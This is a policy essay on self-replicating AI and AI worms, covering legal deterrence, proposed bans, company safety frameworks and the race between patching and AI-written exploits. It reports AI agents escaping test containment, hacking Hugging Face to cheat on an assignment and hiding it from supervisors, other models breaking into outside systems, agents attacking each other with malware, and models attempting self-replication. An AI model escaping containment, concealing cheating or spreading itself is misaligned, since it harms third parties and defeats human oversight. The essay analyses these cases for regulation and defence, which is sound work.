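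Worms are a poor way to make money. Extorting thousands of small victims takes more negotiation than extorting one large company, and a worm attracts attention in many places at once. The payment addresses in WannaCry received only about $250,000, partly because of errors in its code. By contrast, North Korea stole $81 million in a single attack on Bangladesh's central bank.

Better security is the most plausible reason why individuals stopped launching major worms. The search for profit cannot explain why the early kind of worm disappeared. Of the 13 major worms released by 2004, only Mimail was clearly meant to make money, and two others may have been. The people behind the rest had little reason to switch to extortion unless their aims had changed. Among organised criminals, the move to quieter attacks probably explains much of the change. The law contributed somewhat to that move, since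 one reason to stay quiet is to avoid the police.

Johansmeyer is sceptical of deterrence more generally, because cyberattacks have become frequent and mundane. The losses have also been small enough to absorb, and the recorded total for 27 years is only slightly more than the world lost to natural disasters in 2024. Johansmeyer concludes that governments should put more effort into resilience and recovery. This is a reasonable response to ordinary attacks, but the absence of a truly devastating attack is weak evidence against deterrence, because we would also expect it if deterrence worked on the few attackers capable of one.

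### Why Conficker's makers held back

Conficker is probably the best evidence that fear of being caught can restrain the people behind a worm. They had a network of about 10 million Windows computers and hardly used it. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises an explanation that Bowden found in a journal for US officials with security clearances. The makers were probably criminals who wanted a platform for theft, but the worm spread much further than they intended. Security experts around the world were soon watching the network, which became, in Bowden's words, "too hot to use".

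Some observers said something similar at the time. In eWeek's *Conficker's Big Day Passes Quietly, but Was It Really a Bust?*, an analyst thought the worm's makers were unlikely to be trying to sell the network, given its profile. Halstead and Righetti accept the explanation and add that they know of no criminal group that has released a worm designed to damage as many machines as possible.

The people who fought Conficker had a different explanation. Infected machines checked a long, changing list of web addresses for instructions, and a coalition of security companies and internet authorities, the Conficker Working Group, blocked those addresses. The group considered its biggest success to be preventing the worm's author from gaining control of the network (Conficker Working Group, 2010). If that is right, the author may have been unable to use most of it. The two explanations are compatible,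 since the group also thought the author did not seem to try very hard.

The restraint was also incomplete. In April 2009 the security company Kaspersky saw some Conficker-infected machines receive scareware, which shows false virus warnings to frighten people into buying useless software. Two years later, Ukrainian police linked Conficker to a scareware ring. *Department of Justice Disrupts International Cybercrime Rings Distributing Scareware* put that ring's victims at 960,000 and their losses at $72 million. KrebsOnSecurity found it unclear how large a part the worm had played. Even if the worm accounted for all the losses, they would come to about $7 per infected computer.

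Conficker's makers seem to have held back although nobody had publicly identified them. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* lists the inability to attribute the worm to anyone as a key failure of the campaign against it. Prosecutors eventually charged several Ukrainians and a Swede. The risk of arrest can therefore influence professional criminals even when it is years away, because they have an income to protect and other ways to earn it.

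This kind of deterrence did not stop Conficker's makers from releasing it, and as many as 500,000 computers were still infected a decade later. In the formula for expected harm, deterrence reduced the damage but not the number of releases. It worked only because Conficker waited for orders, which gave its makers a chance to reconsider. The maker of an AI worm that pursued its goal without further instructions would not have that chance.

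### Who would be willing to release a worm

Halstead and Righetti also asked, for different kinds of attackers, how likely it was that at least one would be willing within a year to release a worm that encrypts, wipes or corrupts data, if they were able. Four cybersecurity experts and 13 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments answered in December 2025 and January 2026.

| Kind of attacker | Estimated number | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median forecaster |
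|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Organised group | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State with strong capabilities | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Leading state | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

With only four experts, one different answer could move a median a lot. Halstead and Righetti chose the experts partly because they were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study. The medians also don't reflect how wide the disagreement was. Across the whole sample, estimates for every kind of attacker ranged from close to 0% to more than 60%.

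Nearly everyone expects some individual to be willing, and the history of worms supports this. By Halstead and Righetti's count, individuals launched between four and nine destructively motivated worms from 1998 to 2005. Organised groups are harder to judge. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that one would be willing at only 4%, mainly because criminal groups were very likely capable of such attacks between 1998 and 2008 but never launched a worm that they could foresee causing country-scale damage. But the category also includes terrorist organisations, which might not care about prosecution. No terrorist group has launched a major worm, although it is unclear whether any has been able to.

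The three answers for organised groups are easier to compare as rates per group. If 500 groups decide independently, a 4% chance that at least one is willing in a given year means that about one group in 12,000 is willing. A 60% chance means about one in 550, and a 90% chance about one in 220. All three answers imply that nearly every group would refrain, and they differ on how rare the exceptions are.

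The threat of criminal punishment hardly matters to states. US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry, but North Korea is not going to extradite him. Governments have more reason to fear diplomatic retaliation and damage at home. NotPetya harmed companies in Russia, which may be one reason Russia has not released another worm. North Korea has less to lose, since few of its systems are connected to the internet.

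### When many people are capable

Prohibition is much less effective when a large number of people can commit the crime. Suppose that *n* people are able to release a worm and that each of them does so in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

*chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

With a million capable people and a *p* of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of releases is ten a year. Now suppose that the law deters some of these people completely and has no effect on the others:

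| Share deterred | People still willing to consider it | Expected releases per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

A criminal law that deterred nine out of ten people who would otherwise release a worm would be unusually effective. But if it cut releases from an average of ten a year to one, at least one release in a given year would still be more likely than not. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a single release can do. If each worm causes limited damage, the law prevents nine-tenths of the harm. If the first worm can infect most of the vulnerable machines in the world, the chance of at least one release matters more, and the law reduces that chance by only about a third.

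The table probably overstates the law's effect, because the people it deters tend to be those least likely to release a worm anyway. If the most determined 10% account for half of the expected releases, deterring everyone else would still leave five expected releases a year and a 99% chance of at least one. Releases may also not be independent, since one attack can inspire imitators and a well-publicised conviction can deter many people at once.

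Reducing the number of capable people has the same effect in the formula as deterring them. If only 1,000 people could write a successful worm, the chance of a release would be 1% a year even with no deterrence. Better security probably reduced the number of capable people after 2004.

AI could reverse this. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. By their estimate of how many such hackers there are, that would be between 2,500 and 25,000 people. If the survey's medians of 85% and 99% for this kind of attacker are right, and the quarter who gain the ability are as willing as the rest, the chance that at least one of them would be willing in a given year is between 38% and 68%. Deterring nine-tenths of them would cut that chance to between 5% and 11%, so criminal penalties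 could still do a lot of good at this scale.

The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits than its predecessors, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. If the ability spread from professionals to hobbyists, penalties would have to deter a far larger share of people for the same result. For a given *p*, every tenfold increase in the number of capable people cancels the benefit of deterring nine-tenths of them.

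## Bans aimed at AI developers and models

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a ban on models that can replicate can target far fewer people than a law against releasing worms, which has to deter everyone who could write one. The ban can also take effect before anyone releases a model. A government could restrict the training of such models, the way companies test them, their release to customers, or the publication of their weights.

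Because there are few companies, a ban has a better chance of preventing any release. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of ten companies has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous replicating model in a given year. A law that cuts each company's chance to 1% reduces the chance of at least one release from 65% to about 10%. In the earlier example with a million potential worm authors, an equally effective law still left a release more likely than not.

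### What the proposals cover

The most direct proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on a list of "red lines", published as the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first is that an AI should never "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both making exact copies and creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". Another rules out AI that can, on its own, carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The statement has no legal force, although officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented it to them, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

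The words "be able to" make this a ban on a capability. The World Economic Forum (2025) instead gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour that AI should not engage in. A ban on the capability lets a regulator act before any copying happens, but it also prohibits models that would never copy themselves. The words "and assistance" extend the ban to AI worms. A criminal who releases a worm has approved of its copying, so a rule that required only approval would not cover it.

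Even the IDAIS wording would not cover the closed models in Palisade's tests that installed a weaker open-weight model instead of themselves, unless the break-in did enough damage to cross the IDAIS line on cyberattacks.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention replication.

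The bill would affect replicating AI mainly through its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) gives the first as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another as the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of these traits, even for use inside a company. A model able to direct an AI worm would probably be banned for its hacking ability alone.

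The bill would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for the next Congress to take up a "skinny bill" aimed at AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a bill could leave replicating AI uncovered, since an AI can copy itself without improving.

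Lawmakers in the United Kingdom also want to ban superintelligence, as Perrigo (2026) describes in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A ban that applied only to superintelligence would not cover the models that have replicated so far. One of them has just 27 billion parameters and falls far short of general human ability. By contrast, the Office of Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* names self-replication but does not forbid it. The bill would fund research and set up a programme at NIST, the US standards institute, to develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication and prevent it.

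European Union law mentions replication but does not ban it. A recital of the AI Act lists the risk of models "making copies of themselves", but recitals only explain the law and impose no duties. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

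### Replication in company safety frameworks

AI companies used to treat replication as a reason to hold a model back until it had stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's capabilities, originally required a stricter level, ASL-3, for models capable of autonomous replication. Air and colleagues report that version 2.0, in 2024, made this capability a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3, and that version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly moved replication from the risks the company tracks to a research category, so the capability no longer affects whether OpenAI releases a model.

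OpenAI's reason was that the research categories did not meet its criteria for tracking, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Replication now seems to meet at least two of these criteria, because Palisade's tests measure it directly and the release of a self-copying AI is hard to undo. In Anthropic's case, one plausible reason is that ASL-3 mainly protects against weight theft and misuse, and these protections would do little about a model that installs somebody else's open weights on its own initiative.

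These changes matter less for AI worms than for an AI that rents its hardware and has no need to hack, because worms need hacking ability to spread and OpenAI still tracks it.

The companies made these changes while success rates on AISI's replication tests were rising steeply. Supporters of legislation see companies' freedom to make such changes as the problem with voluntary rules. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses all three of failing to back them up. Casar told reporters that letting companies act on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

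### The case for a ban

The argument for a ban is strongest for AI that copies itself on its own initiative, because no penalty can deter the AI but a company can decide not to build it. There is some evidence that models would try to replicate in the wrong circumstances. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Zhang and others put language models under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines. More than half of the models tried to replicate. The experiment didn't measure how often models would do this in ordinary use, but a developer that runs millions of agents has to worry about rare behaviour too.

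A ban also acts before release, the only point where control is easy, because one company still holds the weights and can delete them. If the AI later leaves its developer's machines and starts copying itself, there is "no single off switch", as Air and colleagues put it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues on similar grounds that governments should not wait for another warning shot. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" and endorsed the Sanders bill.

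Large training runs are easier to find than a person writing a worm at home. IDAIS proposed that governments require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, with the full text of an example treaty and a plan for locating and monitoring existing AI chips.

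### Models that are already public

All these arguments are about models that do not exist yet or that one company still controls. But the three Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's laboratory are already public, as are the agent programs that ran them, and Palisade has published its prompts and set-up scripts. A government could order websites to remove these files, but it could not recall the copies people already have.

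The Sanders bill would address this by banning possession. If a Qwen model counts as able to hack into computers, everyone who has downloaded it would be breaking the law. Banning possession gives up the main advantage of a ban on developers, that it has to bind only a few companies. The police would have to find a file on private computers, and the people most likely to keep it would include those planning to misuse it.

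Thresholds based on computing power would probably miss these models as well. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training a standard model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so

*tokens needed to reach the threshold = 10^25 ÷ (6 × number of parameters)*

For a model with 27 billion parameters, the threshold corresponds to about 62 trillion training tokens. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, reported using about 36 trillion for its earlier Qwen3 family. The 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself across three hops may therefore be well below the threshold. Regulators could lower it, but they would have to supervise many more developers.

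A ban could still prevent the problem from getting worse. The open-weight models in these tests succeeded against easy targets, and stronger ones could probably enter machines that are safe today. If governments stopped companies from publishing stronger weights, defenders would have longer to prepare. But a ban that covered only the leading closed developers might give them very little extra time, because Qwen's open-weight 27-billion-parameter model already matched the closed GPT-5.4 on Palisade's test.

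### Why replication is hard to define and forbid

To forbid a capability, a government has to define it and find out which models have it. Both are difficult for replication because most of the skills involved are ordinary. Apart from breaking into a computer, an AI has to copy large files, install software and start a server, which is work that customers pay coding agents to do. A company that improves its coding agent will therefore usually make it better at replicating too. Air and colleagues make a related point about detection, noting that large model transfers and servers that run models "are routine in ML infrastructure".

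SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which an ordinary task led to replicating software. Researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a shared program, each in a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. Over four hours, each concluded that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, planted disguised malicious code and used self-replicating malware against one another. Nobody had asked for the malware, which was a tool rather than a copy of the AI.

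In this experiment, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached a truce in 98% of its runs, although it often locked the other agents out first. Older models, such as Opus 4.6, more often ended the conflict by force or failed to end it. A ban based on capability would treat Mythos 5 as the more dangerous model, even though it was better at resolving the conflict. A ban based on behaviour would avoid this, but it would depend on tests that predict how a model will behave after release.

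Capability can also come from combining parts. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect a fully autonomous cyberweapon to consist of several specialised modules, such as one that looks for vulnerabilities, one that writes code and one that plans the operation. Each module might pass a test for replication even if the whole system could replicate.

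IDAIS would make developers responsible for demonstrating that their models cannot cross a red line. For replication, this takes a lot of testing. GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy in the 85 Palisade runs where it did not refuse, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. At that rate, an infected machine would produce one copy every 29 attempts on average, or about every 26 hours at 54 minutes per attempt.

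If an infected machine goes unnoticed for ten days, it has time for about 267 attempts, so its success rate must be below about 0.4% to keep the reproduction number below one. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 800 runs with no successes. A large company could do that many runs, but the result would apply only to the harness and targets in the test. The same model might succeed with a better harness, and an outsider with the weights could try as many harnesses as they liked.

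### Enforcement across borders

A national ban binds only the developers and users a country can reach. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, are Chinese companies, so an American law could not directly stop them from publishing new weights. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the US government to seek such an agreement.

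The prospects for an agreement are mixed. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials, including a call for the world to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". These statements fall well short of accepting inspections. In the United States, Representative Ro Khanna has called for inspections and safety standards, but President Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI at the United Nations in September 2026.

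Governments may also want such systems. Dubber and Lazar say a state might build an autonomous cyberweapon to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water supplies, or to serve as a "dead hand" that retaliates even if the state has lost its leaders or its internet connection. The second use might appeal especially to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar think these incentives will push states to deploy such weapons before testing them fully. They regard the weapons' development as inevitable, so instead of relying on a ban, they recommend keeping the weapons away from rogue actors, researching defences against them, and making infrastructure more resilient, including with backups that work without computers.

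A national ban would still have some use despite these limits. American law can reach American laboratories, and an accidental escape from one of them would do harm even if later escapes happened in other countries. But because of these limits, countries with a ban would still need defences against replicating AI from elsewhere.

### Incidents during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several lawful developers found that their models had entered other organisations' systems. In the largest case, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to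 discover the breach.

Anthropic disclosed four cybersecurity incidents between July and September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it said that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during testing.

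None of these accounts describes a model copying its weights to another machine. But the models got into real systems without anyone at the companies intending it, and at OpenAI the breach went unnoticed for nearly two weeks. In that time, an AI that spread as fast as Guan and colleagues' worm could spread from each infected machine to several hundred.

Whether a ban would have helped depends on which activity it restricted:

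| Rule | Effect on the test incidents | Effect on open-weight models already public |
|---|---|---|
| No release to customers | None, since the incidents happened in tests | None |
| No publication of weights | None | Existing copies remain, but no new models join them |
| No training of models that can hack | Would have prevented them if companies complied | Existing copies remain |
| No possession of such models | Would have prevented them if companies complied | Makes holding a copy illegal, but police have to find it |
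| Containment standards for tests | Might have prevented them or ended them sooner | None |

A ban on training would have prevented the incidents most reliably, but it would have had major drawbacks. Reason argues that the Sanders bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now, because the bill's sponsors say today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. The outlawed AI would include models that defenders use to find vulnerabilities.

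Existing criminal law fits these cases poorly. The statute used against Morris punishes intentional access without authorisation, and no employee seems to have intended the break-ins. The Sanders bill also covers reckless violations, which would give companies a reason to be more careful with models they know to be dangerous. But the bill would make it an offence to have such a model at all, however carefully the company contained it.

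Containment standards would address the cause more directly. A regulator could require companies to cut test machines off from the internet, verify this before every run, have someone watch the agents, and report escapes within hours. It would not have to decide which models can replicate, which is an advantage because enforcing a ban on a capability requires testing for it, and these incidents happened during capability tests. Such standards would bind the few companies with the strongest models, where rules are easiest to enforce, but would not restrain a criminal running a downloaded model.

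## Whether patching can keep pace with AI attackers

A ban in one country does not keep out replicating AI from another, so governments also need machines that are hard to break into. Patching is the usual way to secure them. Somebody has to discover the vulnerability, write a fix, test it, release it, and install it on every machine that runs the software. AI has greatly sped up discovery and the writing of fixes, but it has sped up installation much less, and installation usually takes the longest.

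### From discovery to release

Mythos found a vulnerability in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Halstead and Righetti report that in tests before its release, Mythos found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The older Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Fourteen were severe, about a fifth as many severe ones as Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had fixed in the previous year.

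Vendors now publish far more patches. Microsoft fixed 1,093 vulnerabilities in November 2026 and more than 1,400 in October (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier it was fixing about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many. Microsoft combines most Windows fixes into one monthly update, so administrators do not have to install a thousand separate patches. But a bigger update changes more of the system at once, so companies have more to test before they install it.

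Writing and testing a fix used to take weeks. *Talos* (2017), a study of ways to protect software that has no patch yet, found an average of about a month and a half between disclosure and patch. Developers had to work out what was wrong and how serious it was, write the fix, and run regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything else. Developers of the file server ProFTPD made five attempts to fix one vulnerability, the last of them 96 days after the first. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe a shorter delay because most patches are ready before disclosure. The two accounts may differ partly because *Talos* sometimes counted from a bug report rather than an official announcement.

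A fix does not help users until the vendor releases it. In open-source projects, anyone can read the changed code in the meantime and work out what was wrong. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, examined 18 Firefox fixes and found a median of 19 days between the public code change and the release that users could install. Mozilla has recently moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

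Many programs also contain components from other developers, and when a component is fixed, the program's own developers have to adopt the fix before their users can get it. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) examined how developers of Java packages respond to vulnerabilities in the components they use. In 63% of cases a fixed version was already available, but the developers took a median of 151 days to adopt it.

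### Automated repair

The largest public test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA competition that ended in August 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and fix vulnerabilities in real open-source programs without human help. In the final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of computing power and $50,000 of language model credit (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). A fix was supposed to remove the vulnerability and leave the program working.

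The systems found 54 and patched 43 of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. DARPA says 70 were planted and Zhang and colleagues say 63, so the systems patched either 61% or 68% of them. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of those. According to DARPA, teams on average submitted a patch within 45 minutes and spent about $152 per task.

Forty-five minutes is not directly comparable with the month and a half in *Talos*, because no busy maintainer in the competition had to read the patches and decide whether to accept them. The organisers also excluded five projects from scoring because those projects lacked the test programs that the systems relied on to trigger faults. The penalty for errors was mild, since a system that was right only half the time on a project lost 6% of its points there. No vendor could ship updates with that error rate.

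The systems have been slow to reach ordinary developers. All seven teams published their code, but it depended on the competition's cloud set-up, which no longer exists. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, call the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". They adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, and it found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them severe. DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their own systems on important software, and they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

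### Getting patches installed

Two reforms at Microsoft suggest that policy can shorten the last step, getting patches installed. In October 2003, Microsoft began releasing patches on a fixed day each month so that administrators could plan for them. In 2004, an update to Windows XP made automatic installation the default. The share of users with up-to-date systems reportedly rose from 5% to 90%. These figures are rough, but so large a change is plausible because most people never alter a default setting. Major worms became much rarer over the same years, although better email filters, which arrived at about the same time, may have contributed.

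Later data are patchy and measure different things:

| Period | Software | Installation |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 | Various programs | Half of users after about 100 days |
| 2020 | Windows 10 | 90% after a week |
| 2021 | Windows | 80–90% after a month |
| 2021 | Exchange, Microsoft's email server | 80% of servers after 10 days, over 92% after 23 |
| Two years to February 2026 | Vulnerabilities that attackers were known to use | Half after 87 days |
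| 2026 | Windows Autopatch, an update service for organisations | 90% of devices receive the update within 7 days, with a forced restart on day 11 |

In the earliest period, it took 15 to 268 days for half of users to install a patch, depending on the program. Differences this large suggest that how a vendor delivers patches matters a great deal. The Exchange figures come from an emergency in which attackers were already breaking into servers and the vulnerabilities were in the news, so they are probably close to the best administrators can do by hand.

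The 87-day median comes from the credit-rating firm Moody's. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 107 days for other vulnerabilities. Knowing that attackers were using a vulnerability therefore sped up patching by only about three weeks. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of widely used software install a patch within two weeks to three months, but the Moody's data suggest that this is too optimistic for many organisations.

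Companies may not know how slowly they patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that they measure how long patches take to reach every affected machine and set a target for critical patches. They can then work out which checks protect them from a bad update and which are only bureaucratic habit.

### Attacks within days or hours

Attackers learn what a patch fixed by comparing the old software with the new. This used to be slow work for specialists. WannaCry appeared 59 days after the patch for the vulnerability it used. The security company Mandiant found in a 2020 analysis that attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

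Xiao and colleagues tested how much AI shortens the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit. They gave models the changes in 18 Firefox patches, and a preview version of Mythos wrote working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours, finishing the first in under an hour. An attacker who started using this model on the day the fix became public could have had that first exploit 18 days before Firefox users could install the patch. The model also produced eight exploits from 21 Windows patches without source code, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. It would have finished all eight before any device on Windows Autopatch received the update.

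None of these exploits would by itself let a worm into a new machine. The Firefox tests ran the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, outside the browser, and the Windows vulnerabilities help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. A worm that had already got in could use the Windows exploits to gain administrator rights.

On 31 August 2026, an attacker set AI agents to write exploits for two vulnerabilities in PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing. The vulnerabilities had been public for four days, and the agents broke into the first victim in under four hours, according to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter from the investment firm a16z. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* found that the agents breached 11 organisations within 26 seconds once the main attack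 began. In all, they breached 440 servers at 395 organisations, according to *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026). The attacker ran the agents centrally, so this was not a worm, but a worm could use the same exploits.

Official deadlines are much longer than four days. In November 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies until the end of the month to patch an Outlook vulnerability that attackers were already using (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*). An agency could meet that deadline and remain exposed for almost three weeks. No deadline would have been short enough for two vulnerabilities that leaked in October in PHP, a language that most websites use. Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were trying to exploit them 12 hours before a fix existed.

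So far, however, the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploit has not grown in proportion to the number found. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft vulnerabilities by the end of November, 4.7 times the number for 2025. Attackers were known to have used 21 of them, compared with 23 the year before. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar finding from the security company VulnCheck, where a researcher said AI was helping people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them. This is good evidence that most of the new discoveries have helped defenders, but weaker evidence about worms, because some attacks go unnoticed and a worm may need only one good exploit.

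### Worms that spread faster than people patch

The objection that AI will outpace patching has two forms, one of which concerns speed. The table assumes that a vendor releases a patch on the day a worm starts to spread from a single machine, and that the worm can use only the vulnerability the patch fixes. It compares how long the worm would take to reach a million machines, if nothing slowed it, with how many people would have installed the patch by then. It uses three doubling times: WannaCry's, the average for the worm that Guan and colleagues built, and the three days assumed earlier for home devices.

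| Doubling time | Time to a million machines | Patched at the 2008–2014 pace | Patched at the Exchange pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 1 day | 0.7% | About 15% |
| 38 hours | 32 days | 20% | Over 92% |
| 3 days | 60 days | 34% | Over 92% |

The objection holds for the fastest worms. Even at the Exchange pace, hardly anyone would patch in time, and people cannot patch much faster by hand. Only patches installed before the outbreak would help. Against the slower worms, the Exchange pace would remove most of the targets long before the worm reached a million machines. But slow worms are most likely on home devices, whose owners seldom patch as quickly as email server administrators do in an emergency.

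AI also shortens the time before an outbreak starts, which used to protect people who patched promptly. Lohn and Jackson model installation as a constant daily chance that each remaining machine gets the patch. If the average patch gap is *m* days and attackers need *x* days after the patch's release to write an exploit, then

*average days of exposure to the exploit = m × e^(−x/m)*

At the 2008–2014 pace, half of users patch within 100 days, but *m* is about 144 days because some take far longer. With WannaCry's delay of 59 days, the average machine is exposed for 96 days. If AI cuts the delay to almost nothing, exposure rises by half, to 144 days. At the Exchange pace, *m* is about six days, so exposure rises from almost zero to six days. Organisations that patch within a week or two used to be almost completely safe from exploits based on published patches. AI removes that safety, though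 they are still exposed for far less time than everyone else.

### Worms with several ways in

The other form of the objection is that an AI worm can try another way in when it finds one closed. The Morris worm posed a similar problem in 1988. It had four ways in, and the patches that Berkeley posted fixed two of them but did not stop it from guessing passwords.

A simple example shows how several weaknesses add up. Suppose that a worm can use any of *k* weaknesses, that each is present on a share *p* of machines, and that they occur independently. Then

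*share of machines exposed = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

With five weaknesses, each on 10% of machines, 41% of machines are exposed. Closing one of the five everywhere still leaves 34%. Whether that is enough depends on how well the worm spreads. The last column below is for a worm that would have a reproduction number of 3.3 if every machine were exposed and that picks its targets at random:

| Weaknesses closed | Machines still exposed | Reproduction number |
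|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1.35 |
| One | 34% | 1.13 |
| Two | 27% | 0.89 |
| Three | 19% | 0.63 |
| Four | 10% | 0.33 |

Closing one weakness slows this worm and closing two stops it, so defenders do not have to fix everything. But a single patch is much less effective against it than against an ordinary worm, and a worm that spreads more easily would survive more patches.

Real weaknesses are not independent, because a badly managed machine tends to have several. If all five were on the same 10% of machines, only those machines would be exposed, but closing any four weaknesses would protect none of them. In that case it would be better to fix the worst machines completely than to fix one weakness everywhere.

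A worm can also learn of new vulnerabilities during an outbreak. The one that Guan and colleagues built did so by reading the notices that vendors and researchers publish to help defenders. An old model can therefore keep up with new vulnerabilities as long as it can read about them. Guan and colleagues conclude that such a worm could act within days of a notice's publication, faster than most organisations patch. Their experiment supports the claim about the worm's speed better than the comparison with organisations, since nobody was trying to patch the network.

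Some weaknesses have no patch. If an employee reuses a password across several machines, or an administrator leaves a private service open to the internet, the software is working as intended. A vendor can ship safer default settings, but only the people who run the machine can change its passwords or decide who needs access to it. A company could therefore install every patch on the day of release and still let a worm in.

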